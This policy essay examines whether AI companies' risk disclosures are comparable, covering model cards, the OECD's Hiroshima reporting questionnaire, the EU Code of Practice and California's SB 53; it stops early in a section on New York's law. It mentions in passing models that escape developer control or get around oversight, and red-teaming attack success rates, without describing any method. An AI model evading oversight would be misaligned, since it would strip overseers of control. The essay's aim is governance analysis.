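# Comparability of AI Risk Disclosures under Voluntary and Legal Reporting Frameworks

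## What companies disclose about AI risk, and what makes two disclosures comparable

In an AI risk disclosure, a company that builds AI reports the harm its systems could do and the steps it takes to prevent that harm. The harms range from biased outputs to severe risks such as assistance with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. Most disclosures come from frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies reported on severe risks almost entirely by choice until 2025. California and the European Union have since made some of this reporting compulsory. Older securities law also requires publicly traded companies to disclose material risks to investors.

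Two companies' disclosures are comparable if a reader can use them to tell which company is safer or does more about risk. A hospital choosing between two models needs comparable disclosures, as does an official deciding which developer to inspect first.

### The documents

Two of the documents below exist because of particular legal regimes. Companies write the Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. They send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Companies write the transparency report under California's frontier model law.

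| Document | Contents | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How the company will test for severe risks, and what it will do if it finds them | Frontier developer | The public; in the EU, the AI Office | The company |
| System card (or model card) | Tests, limits and safeguards | Developer | Users, researchers, the public | One model |
| Transparency report | Basic facts about a new model; from large developers, also summaries of risk assessments | Frontier developer under California's law | The public | One model |
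| Model Report | How the company identified, analysed and reduced severe risks | Signatory of the Code of Practice | The AI Office | One model |
| Risk report | An argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable | Frontier developer | The public and outside reviewers | The company's models, including those it uses only in-house |
| Incident report | What went wrong and when | Developer | State or EU officials | One event |
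| Annual filing | Business, finances and material risks | Company with publicly traded shares | Investors and the securities regulator | The whole company |

These types of disclosure sometimes overlap. For example, California's *SB 53* (2025) lets a developer include its transparency report in a system card. The risk report is the newest type. Anthropic issued its first in early 2026 to assess how much catastrophic risk its AI systems pose, given their abilities and the company's safeguards.

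Officials see much that the public does not. In California, companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovery. Starting in 2027, the public gets a yearly summary without company names. Europe's deadlines are shorter for some events, at two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Officials may therefore be able to compare two companies on points that journalists and customers cannot.

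### Process and results

Companies freely mix reports of process and reports of results in their AI risk disclosures. For example, "We run red-teaming" describes a process, while "Attacks succeeded in 4% of trials" gives a result. In red-teaming, testers stage attacks on a model to try to make it do what it should refuse to do. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, which contains the company's answers to a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7, includes the clause "we red-team the resulting models". Readers learn from this clause that the attacks take place, but not how often they succeed.

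Reports of process can still show which company does more, if the wording is precise. For example, two developers can both truthfully write that they red-team when one hires outside specialists for three months and the other asks two employees to spend an afternoon on it. Reports of results bear more directly on which model is safer, but a company that attacks its own model harder will usually find more failures and look worse than a company that barely tried. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warned in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a duty to publish results could discourage rigorous testing.

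### Five conditions for comparability

Two disclosures are comparable when:

- they answer the same question;
- they describe the same unit, whether a company, a model or a product;
- they use the same measure, taken under the same conditions;
- they hold for the same date;
- they make claims that someone outside the company could check.

Two companies could each write that their catastrophic risk is low and mean different things, because the term has more than one definition. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, uses the same phrase for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization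 of global systems", and a footnote leaves the statutory definition to separate compliance documents. If a model carried out an unsupervised cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage, the attack would meet California's definition but probably not Anthropic's.

The unit a disclosure covers matters because a model is only one part of what people use. A product adds filters, account checks and other software that may block a request the model alone would answer. A company-wide statement is broader still. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 sets of answers to the OECD's questionnaire and found that, in response to the same questions, 13 organisations described company-wide practice, 10 combined it with material on specific models, and one wrote mainly about a model.

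Measures are hard to compare without details of the test conditions. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and its score depends on elicitation, which is the tools, prompts, extra attempts or further training that testers use to draw out the model's full ability.

The dates of two disclosures affect whether they are comparable, but are easy to overlook. Developers change their models and safeguards after release, and attackers find new methods, so a system card describes a model as it stood when the company tested it. The rules also change. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its scaling policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, so a passing score under one version may not mean the same thing under the next.

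The last condition, that someone could check the claim, does not require publication, since a regulator with the test logs or an outside assessor with access to the model could check it. But the claim has to be definite. *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) reports that the policy researcher Lisa Soder complained at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 about company commitments built on phrases like "we may decide". Nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. Fuller documents do not solve the problem by themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the company's risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

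A single failed condition can make a comparison between two disclosures misleading. In a hypothetical case, two developers, Alder and Birch, each publish one figure about their newest model. Alder reports that attacks succeeded in 4% of trials and Birch reports 9%, so Alder's model looks more than twice as safe. Four of the conditions for comparability hold. Both companies tested whether an attacker could obtain instructions for making a nerve agent, tested the model as customers use it, with safeguards on, ran their tests in the same week, and let an outside assessor repeat them.

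However, Alder and Birch measured success differently. Alder counted each attempt as one trial. Birch gave the attacker ten attempts per trial and recorded a success if any of them worked. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. With Alder's *p* of 0.04, that is about 34%, compared with Birch's 9%. Birch's 9% implies a success rate of about 0.9% per attempt, less than a quarter of Alder's. On these assumptions, Birch's model is safer, even though Birch published the higher success rate.

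Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and some requests are harder than others. So the formula would give only a rough conversion even if both companies stated their number of attempts. If they omitted the number, a reader would not know a conversion was needed.

### From model cards to law

The hope of comparing models through a standard record predates the current concern with catastrophic risk. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that each released model carry a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, the data and measures used to evaluate it, and its performance for groups defined by traits such as age, race and sex. They had in mind the datasheets that come with electronic components. Their two sample cards described a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector, and their main worry was that models worked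 worse for some people than for others. They wrote that if the practice became standard, potential users could "compare and contrast different models in a well-informed way".

They did not prescribe a common test, though, and they let developers tailor the headings. Model cards were still widely adopted. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can download. They found a card for 498 of the models and safety-specific fields for 376. Many safety passages gave only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, without describing how anyone had tested it. How much a card contained depended on the developer's habits and was almost unrelated to how many people used the model.

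AI risk disclosures began to cover severe risks with the commitments that leading US developers made to the White House in July 2023. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the full text, which has eight points. The companies promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety processes and to publish "the results of adversarial testing" for significant new models. They would report dangerous capabilities only as far as they judged disclosure responsible. The commitments were to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

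Small differences in wording affected who had to report what. The July text applied to models more powerful than any the industry had released. A second version in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company that improved on its own best model without surpassing the industry's therefore had to report under the September text but not the July one.

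In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below those thresholds. The signatories said that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. But each company chose its own thresholds and could define them by a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use, so two companies could both keep the commitments with thresholds that have no common scale.

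Four more companies joined later. By March 2025, shortly after the Paris summit, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The companies focused on different risks. Sara Hooker, head of research at Cohere, which builds AI for businesses, told the summit that Cohere had concentrated on privacy, security, data and multilingual effects, while others wrote about "more sci fi, long-term risks".

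Legal requirements came next. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California enacted its law on 29 September 2025, after its legislature found that developers' voluntary reporting was not consistently adequate and that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Companies have since begun to write documents to meet these legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, is a public document that brings together the parts of the company's approach relevant to specific regulatory obligations. Anthropic also handles its statutory duties separately from its voluntary policy, so a reader comparing the two companies first needs to check that both documents are of the same kind,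 voluntary or statutory.

### Who needs comparable disclosures

Kolt and colleagues identified three goals for reporting, which were to make people aware of risks, to push developers towards better safety practice, and to give policymakers the information they need to regulate the technology. Under their proposal, governments would receive everything, including details of current and planned training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards, and developers would have to contribute reports to receive any.

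To ease concerns about reputation, they also suggested removing company names from some of the information shared with competitors and experts. Developers could still learn about new kinds of failure, but experts could not work out which company had the better record. Governments with adequate security would get the names. Comparability therefore matters more for some of these goals than for others, and a reporting scheme can let only some readers compare companies.

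What makes two disclosures comparable depends largely on the decision the reader has to make. Regulators need to know which developer to investigate and whether a safeguard common elsewhere is missing, so they need data on both models and companies. Business customers have to choose a product, so a company-wide statement of principle is of limited use to them. Investors decide whether to hold a company's shares and at what price, and they need information about the whole firm, including its exposure to lawsuits and new rules. Researchers want to find out which safeguards work and whether models are getting safer over time, and they depend most on a measure that stays the same.

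The main views on how companies should report differ in which readers they put first. Supporters of voluntary, flexible reporting, such as the OECD's questionnaire, want many kinds of organisation to take part and learn from one another. California's lawmakers required large developers to publish and follow their own safety rules. The EU's Code of Practice relies on prescribed reports to a regulator, and securities law relies on disclosure to investors. Two other groups care less about who receives the reports. One wants common tests and report formats, and the other wants outsiders to assess the models and check the companies' claims.

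## The case for voluntary and flexible reporting

Supporters of voluntary reporting want AI companies to explain publicly, and largely in their own words, how they manage risk. Their main example is the Hiroshima framework, a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7 without grading the answers.

Much of the case rests on how varied these organisations are. A company that trains a large model knows what data went into it. A company that builds a hiring tool on that model may not know this, but it knows how employers use the tool. The second company would have to leave many blanks on a fixed form designed for the first, whereas both could answer open questions. In its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), Business at OECD, which represents industry at the organisation, welcomed a common format that companies use "at the discretion of individual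 organizations", and expected it to make their measures against risk easier to compare. The OECD also hopes to spare companies duplicate work, so it aligned the questions with several existing risk management schemes, as it explained in *How the G7’s new AI reporting framework could shape the future*.

Supporters also think it is too early to settle what an AI risk report should contain. *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*, an essay on the OECD's website, makes this argument most fully. It says voluntary schemes "can be agile and adaptive" because organisers can revise them as the technology changes, without waiting for a legislature. The essay argues that companies try different practices, publish them and copy what works, and that policymakers can later base standards on the accumulated reports. It cites the internet as a precedent, where voluntary bodies such as the Internet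 Engineering Task Force wrote technical standards that became common reference points.

The internet comparison is weaker than it looks because a company that answers a questionnaire vaguely doesn't face the kind of failure that soon alerts a device's makers when they ignore a networking standard, which is that the device often cannot exchange data with others. The essay also compares the Hiroshima reports with the standardised risk disclosures of large banks, but regulators require many of those disclosures.

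Companies often describe a more practical benefit. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to file, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and seven Japanese companies. Many said that preparing the report had made departments coordinate and had exposed questions about who was responsible for what. Japan's government, which started the Hiroshima process, values the framework partly for this "internal capacity-building", as the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications puts it on its *Reporting Framework* page. The evidence comes from the people who wrote the reports and includes no measure of whether their companies' AI became safer. Still, a company could benefit in this way even if no outsider compared its report with another.

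### How the Hiroshima framework works

The G7 governments launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit. That December they adopted a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In 2024 they asked the OECD for ways to monitor how organisations were voluntarily applying the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD piloted a questionnaire that summer and opened it to all eligible organisations in February 2025.

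The code has 11 actions. In shortened form, they call on organisations to:

1. identify, assess and reduce risks throughout development, including before release;
2. find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release;
3. publish what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are suitable;
4. share information and report incidents responsibly;
5. adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks;
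6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content where this is technically feasible, for example with watermarks;
8. give priority to research that reduces risks to society, safety and security;
9. give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change, disease and poor education;
10. help develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate;
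11. control the data that goes into their systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

None of the code's actions sets a safety level that a company must reach. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the first version of the questionnaire, turns the actions into 39 questions in seven sections.

| Section | Questions | Actions of the code |
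|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 |
| 6. Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
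| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

Most of the questions are open-ended. For example, a company could answer "How does your organization protect privacy?" with a paragraph about its privacy policy or with ten pages on how it removes names from training data. Others can be answered yes or no, such as "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?" A company with one part-time security officer and a company with a security department of fifty could both truthfully answer yes.

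The OECD came closest to requesting measurements in section 1, where it asked whether organisations use "quantitative and/or qualitative risk evaluation metrics", and with what caveats. A company can answer fully by naming its metrics, without giving any values. In section 3, the OECD asked which kinds of information companies already publish, and listed "results of red-teaming or other testing" as one kind. A company can confirm that it publishes such results without repeating them.

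Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may file a report if it is in a member country of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The definition of advanced AI is loose, and the filers include a preparatory school in South Korea. The location requirement is stricter, and Bogen and colleagues point out that it excludes organisations in 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima principles, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

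The OECD's filing rules require an organisation to answer every question, renew its report at least once a year and attest that the information is true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that no question is blank and that the links open. They do not verify the answers or give a score. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or for acting against its own report, but someone else would probably have to discover the problem first.

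### The first cycle

The first reporting cycle partly supported the claim that open-ended questions attract many kinds of organisation. By late November 2025, 24 organisations had filed reports. Nine were Japanese, seven were American and the other eight came from six other countries. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, but three had fewer than ten. They included telephone companies, consultants and software suppliers, as well as frontier developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

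Organisations that knew the framework best were less likely to file reports. Seventeen had joined the task force that helped the OECD design it, and Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of them filed. Meta and Mistral AI, which both train large models, helped with the design but did not file in the first cycle.

Bogen and colleagues, who work mainly at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed the reports, drew on 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework or might use it. They called the framework's flexibility "both an asset and an obstacle". The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Some answers covered the whole company and others covered specific models. Eight organisations wrote mostly as developers of AI, six mostly as deployers, and the rest as a mixture or something else.

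About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other pages. Some used links to add detail to an answer, while others, more often large companies that already publish many documents, gave a link instead of an answer. Readers then have to search each company's website for the relevant passage. The company may also edit or delete the page later, so a report from April 2025 may link to a policy that the company rewrote in 2026.

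The answers were mostly general. Companies described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, so readers could not judge how well the programmes worked. Most also did not separate current practices from planned ones. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which began with some form of "Does your organization" and had no follow-up requesting detail.

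They also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny, with the staff to answer at length, sometimes gave less specific information than smaller ones. Some of the larger companies pointed to system cards and policy documents of their own design. This complicates the case for flexibility, because supporters expect companies with more to tell to disclose more when questions are open.

Demand for the reports seems to have been low. About half of the survey's respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels related to AI, so awareness among ordinary business customers is probably lower.

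In September 2025, the OECD published a more favourable analysis of the first 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, along with a summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*. The analysis found that organisations with highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and that larger technology companies tended to have more advanced ways of evaluating risk. Companies that sell to consumers published system cards, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts. Only some larger firms were trying out tools such as watermarks to show where content came from.

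Companies can use findings like these for ideas, and governments can use them to see which practices have spread, but the findings do not show which companies carry out a practice well. The OECD itself wrote that comparability across the reports was "sometimes limited", a milder judgment than Bogen and colleagues reached.

### Why companies objected to ranking

Reports differ partly because they are written for different readers. Ema and colleagues identified five audiences: international bodies, policymakers, business partners, the general public and the company's own staff. A supplier writing for business customers may describe its testing in technical detail, while a company seeking public trust chooses familiar examples and plain words. Even common terms such as "safety" and "quality" meant different things in different reports. The researchers suggested that each organisation name its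 main audience at the start of its report and that all organisations use a shared glossary.

Several interviewees did not know whether to write about one model or the whole company, or how much detail to give. Others saw a benefit in the vagueness, because the broad definition of advanced AI allowed companies to take part if they work with small language models or adapt models built elsewhere.

In June 2025 Ema and colleagues brought most of their interviewees together with government officials and academics in Tokyo, and presented criteria for evaluating the reports and a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly. The researchers then advised auditors, rating agencies and journalists against using simple scores, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once it becomes a target. For example, if a rating agency counted the safeguards each company listed,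 companies could raise their scores by splitting one safeguard into three.

The OECD recorded a related fear that ranking "could penalise honesty and deter participation". If two companies have no plan for a stolen model, the one that admits it would rank below the one that writes a confident paragraph about security. This is a good argument against ranking unchecked answers, but checking the answers would weaken it. Ema and colleagues agreed that someone should verify what companies disclose, though they thought audits might belong in a separate scheme.

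The interviews are limited evidence of what industry wants because all 11 companies had already chosen to file under a scheme without scores. The researchers therefore could not learn whether a scheme with scores would have attracted companies that stayed away from this one. They also asked to interview the other eight early filers, including Anthropic, but did not manage to do so.

### What version 2.0 changed

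The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a trial with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) stated in its press release that participants "provide comparable information on their AI practices". The new form, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has 31 numbered questions, many with several parts, in the same seven sections as before. Organisations first mark whether they develop models, build applications or deploy them, and the form shows which questions suit each role. Many questions now start with tick boxes, followed by space for an explanation.

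Question 2, for example, covers how an organisation finds and evaluates risks, and offers 17 practices, including internal red-teaming, red-teaming by independent third parties and automated monitoring. A reader can now count how many companies use independent red-teamers. In 2025, that would have required reading every report closely. The count would still not distinguish thorough exercises from cursory ones.

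The new form also covers AI agents, systems that plan and act with some independence. Organisations report whether they limit the tools an agent may use, log its actions and keep a way to interrupt it. They also report the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable, for which the form cites the Seoul commitments as one model. Organisations without formal thresholds may describe their decision process instead.

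Almost no questions in Version 2.0 call for numbers, and none call for test results. Organisations may give their size in one of four bands and may estimate the staff time and money they spend on compliance. Some questions cover how often they update documents or review practices. Most questions have a "Tools used / Metrics used" field below them, which is for the names of metrics, not their values. A company that publishes summaries of its red-teaming results ticks a box and supplies a link.

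Bogen and colleagues recommended in January that the OECD mix structured and open questions, fit the questions to different roles, and add quantitative measures. The OECD did the first two. It has not explained why it left out quantitative measures, though the OECD (2026) presented the revision mainly as a way to simplify reporting, especially for small and medium-sized companies.

The OECD's revision of its questionnaire supports the claim that voluntary schemes can adapt quickly. The OECD replaced the questionnaire after less than 16 months, whereas the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its standards every five years. But frequent revision makes it harder to compare a company's reports over time. If a company wrote three paragraphs about testing in 2025 and ticked nine boxes in 2026, a reader cannot easily tell whether its testing changed.

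### Why process standards produce little comparable data

Organisations can also state in their Hiroshima reports that they follow an established standard. Version 2.0 has boxes for two of the best known, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO issued with the International Electrotechnical Commission. Both documents mainly concern how an organisation manages AI, so ticking the same box does not necessarily mean that two companies have given comparable evidence about their safety.

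NIST divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Broadly, an organisation assigns responsibility, works out where a system could cause harm, assesses that harm and acts on what it finds. For the third function, each organisation chooses measures to fit its own systems. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements for setting up, running and continually improving an AI management system, as Japan's ministry explains in *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), its guide for prospective participants.

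Suppose two companies both meet ISO/IEC 42001. One accepts a harmful answer to one in 100 dangerous requests, and the other accepts one in 10,000. Both can run a management system around their chosen limits, with named managers, regular reviews and complete records. A customer who knows only that both meet the standard learns something about how they are organised, but not that one tolerates a hundred times as many failures as the other.

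Companies' own safety frameworks are more specific about severe risks than international standards are, but they differ from one another. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk management standards, chiefly ISO 31000 and its application to AI, ISO/IEC 23894. It found that the standards had a mature vocabulary and covered every step from identifying a risk to treating it, but were abstract and not written with frontier AI in mind.

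The thresholds in the companies' frameworks mostly described dangerous abilities rather than specifying quantities. Amazon used one threshold for each kind of risk, while OpenAI used two levels, "high" and "critical". The frameworks rarely tied a threshold to how likely a harm was or how many people it would hurt. Thresholds may therefore lack a common scale even within one company, since a reader cannot tell whether its top levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons represent the same degree of danger.

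Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with aviation. The industry limits failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely to less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. An engineer can apply the same limit to two very different aircraft because it is a rate of a defined event.

Supporters of flexible reporting can fairly answer that aviation had decades of flights and accidents to learn from. Frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, and nobody can yet calculate the rate at which a given model would cause one. If the OECD picked a number now, companies might spend years improving a figure that has little to do with real danger. This is a strong reason not to require an estimate of total risk, but a much weaker reason to leave out results companies already have, such as how many times testers tried to bypass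 a safeguard and how many of those attempts succeeded.

### Whether stricter forms would drive companies away

Critics argue that flexibility defeats the purpose of a common questionnaire, because readers cannot compare answers about different things at different levels of detail. Supporters reply that a stricter form would draw fewer responses, leaving less to compare. Both claims can be true, and how much a stricter form would reduce participation depends on what makes it stricter.

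The more structured form does not seem to have deterred companies. By the end of November 2026, the OECD listed 35 reports under version 2.0, all published since the start of October, compared with 25 under the first version. At least 15 of the 35 came from organisations that had filed before, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 19 came from newcomers. The new form may have helped, because ticking boxes is easier than writing long answers. But ten of the newcomers were French, while none of the first 25 filers was. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, so political encouragement probably explains part of the growth.

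Not every organisation that publicly pledged to use the new form has filed a report, even though the form is easy and has no scores. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 57 organisations had made the pledge by the launch. The OECD encouraged them to file by 1 September to be included in its next analysis. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank all pledged, but none had a version 2.0 report on the list at the end of November.

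Loose questions can also deter companies from reporting. Bogen and colleagues heard that some organisations might stay away because they would have to work out for themselves what to include and how to present it, which is a heavy burden for a small company without policy staff. Companies with strong safety practices, such as heavy spending on testing, also gain little from reports that cannot show their advantage, and would benefit from a form that did. Companies with gaps to hide would prefer the present form, so opposition to stricter reporting may come disproportionately from the companies readers most need information about.

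Companies' response to a required field for numerical test results is untested. The growth under version 2.0 followed a change that made reporting easier, and the objections in Tokyo were to a ranking. Small organisations might well leave if they had to run new tests. But version 2.0 already separates model developers from application developers and deployers, so the OECD could require these results from model developers alone. Bogen and colleagues suggested a similar division, with a lighter form for organisations that would struggle with the main one.

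For the largest developers, the extra work would be modest at first, since many already publish test results in their system cards. But the OECD would receive figures from different tests with different numbers of attempts. To make the figures comparable, it would have to prescribe the test conditions too, as proposals for common report formats would do. Companies would then lose much of the freedom that supporters of flexible reporting want to protect.

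## The case for making companies publish and keep their own safety rules

California's SB 53 lets each large frontier developer set its own rules for managing catastrophic risk but requires it to publish and follow them. If a developer breaks its rules, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Supporters call this approach "trust but verify" and expect it to produce evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later.

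### The argument for "trust but verify"

The approach comes from a group of experts that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. The group, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, and SB 53 became law that September. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), analysing an earlier draft, described the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations with a "light-touch approach", narrower than the bill Newsom had vetoed.

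*Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), bases the case for such laws on an "evidence dilemma" that governments face. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, because AI changes so quickly. A law written around what chatbots say, for example, could miss an AI agent that breaks into another company's database. If lawmakers wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies choose their own safety practices, since they hold much of the technical expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers use the findings to write the next law.

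This approach differs from the voluntary schemes mainly in having legal force. Suppose a company's safety framework promises that outside specialists will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If the company releases a model without those tests, it has broken the law as well as its promise. A competitor that never promised outside tests can skip them without penalty. The attorney general can therefore use SB 53 to enforce each company's own commitments, but not to hold both companies to the same commitments.

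Penalties for broken promises may also encourage companies to promise less, or to word their promises so loosely that nobody can show a breach. Supporters can reply that customers, journalists and rivals will notice a weak framework and the company's reputation will suffer. But that can happen only if readers can tell which frameworks are weak, so the case for SB 53 depends partly on how comparable the frameworks are.

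The case for these rules also depends on verification. California's experts warned that transparency alone was insufficient and that independent bodies needed to validate companies' claims. They cited tobacco companies, which could distort public understanding of their products even though evidence was available. SB 53 went much further on disclosure than on verification.

### What California requires companies to write

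The main document is the safety framework, which the State of California requires only from large frontier developers. It must cover ten topics.

| Topic the framework must address | What the law leaves to the company |
|---|---|
| Using national and international standards and industry best practice | Which standards to use, and how closely to follow them |
| Setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them | Where the thresholds lie, and which tests to run |
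| Applying safeguards in response to the test results | Which safeguards to use, and how well they must work |
| Reviewing risks and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house | Which findings would stop the release or use |
| Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Whom to involve, and how much access to give them |
| Updating the framework | What triggers an update, beyond a yearly review |
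| Protecting the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers that make a model work, from tampering and theft | What kind of attacker the defences should withstand |
| Finding and responding to critical safety incidents | How to watch for incidents, and how to contain them |
| Making sure staff carry out these processes | Who is responsible, and what authority they have |
| Managing risk from in-house use, including models that get around oversight | How to test for this risk, and how much of it to accept |

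The right-hand column is so long because of the law's wording. A company must publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each topic. For example, the company must have thresholds, but the statute does not specify how dangerous a model must be to cross one. One company could set its threshold for biological weapons at giving a novice useful help, and another at guiding the novice through the whole process. The second company would tolerate a more dangerous model, yet both frameworks would cover the topic.

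The legislature deliberately left the measurements to each company. The Assembly committee wrote that the draft it analysed "does not prescribe any particular standards", and the enacted version also requires no metric, test or minimum level of safety. Although the legislature had found that the public needed standardised reporting, the law standardises only the headings. A reader can still turn to the same topic in two frameworks and see what each company has promised, which the Hiroshima reports often do not allow.

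Companies must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. For every frontier developer, the report has to include:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

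Readers can easily compare these facts but learn almost nothing about danger from them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks.

The summary of results is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring a measurement. But the company carries out the assessment under its own framework, so it chooses both the test and how to summarise the outcome. The statute does not specify how much detail a summary needs, so one company might report that a model gave usable instructions for a dangerous procedure in 12 of 400 attempts, while another might report only that its model "did not reach our threshold". The statute encourages companies to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures, but expressly does not require them to.

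SB 53 also requires a company to state how far outside evaluators were involved, and the company can truthfully answer that they were not involved at all. That answer would still help a reader choose between two companies. This is one of the few places where the law makes a company reveal something it might have preferred to leave out.

The transparency report is due only when a company makes a model available to others. Before then, a company may use a powerful model in-house for months, for example to write code or help train its successor. So large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from in-house use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A company that assesses this risk often will have more to send than one that rarely does. The public cannot compare the summaries, because the law exempts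 them from public records requests.

SB 53 also says frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban is not limited to the documents that the law requires, so it seems to reach a blog post or an answer to the Hiroshima questionnaire. It does not apply to statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

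The ban does little against vague claims, such as a claim that a company's safeguards are "robust", because the attorney general would struggle to prove them false. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that made a false claim would break the law but face no fine under it.

The state relies heavily on insiders to catch violations. Companies may not retaliate against employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and monthly updates on any investigation. These protections help when insiders can see a company breaking its promises, but they help less when a test is honest but badly designed, because the company can run it exactly as its framework describes.

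### How New York and Illinois built on the text

New York's legislature first passed a more demanding law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the law into line with California's.

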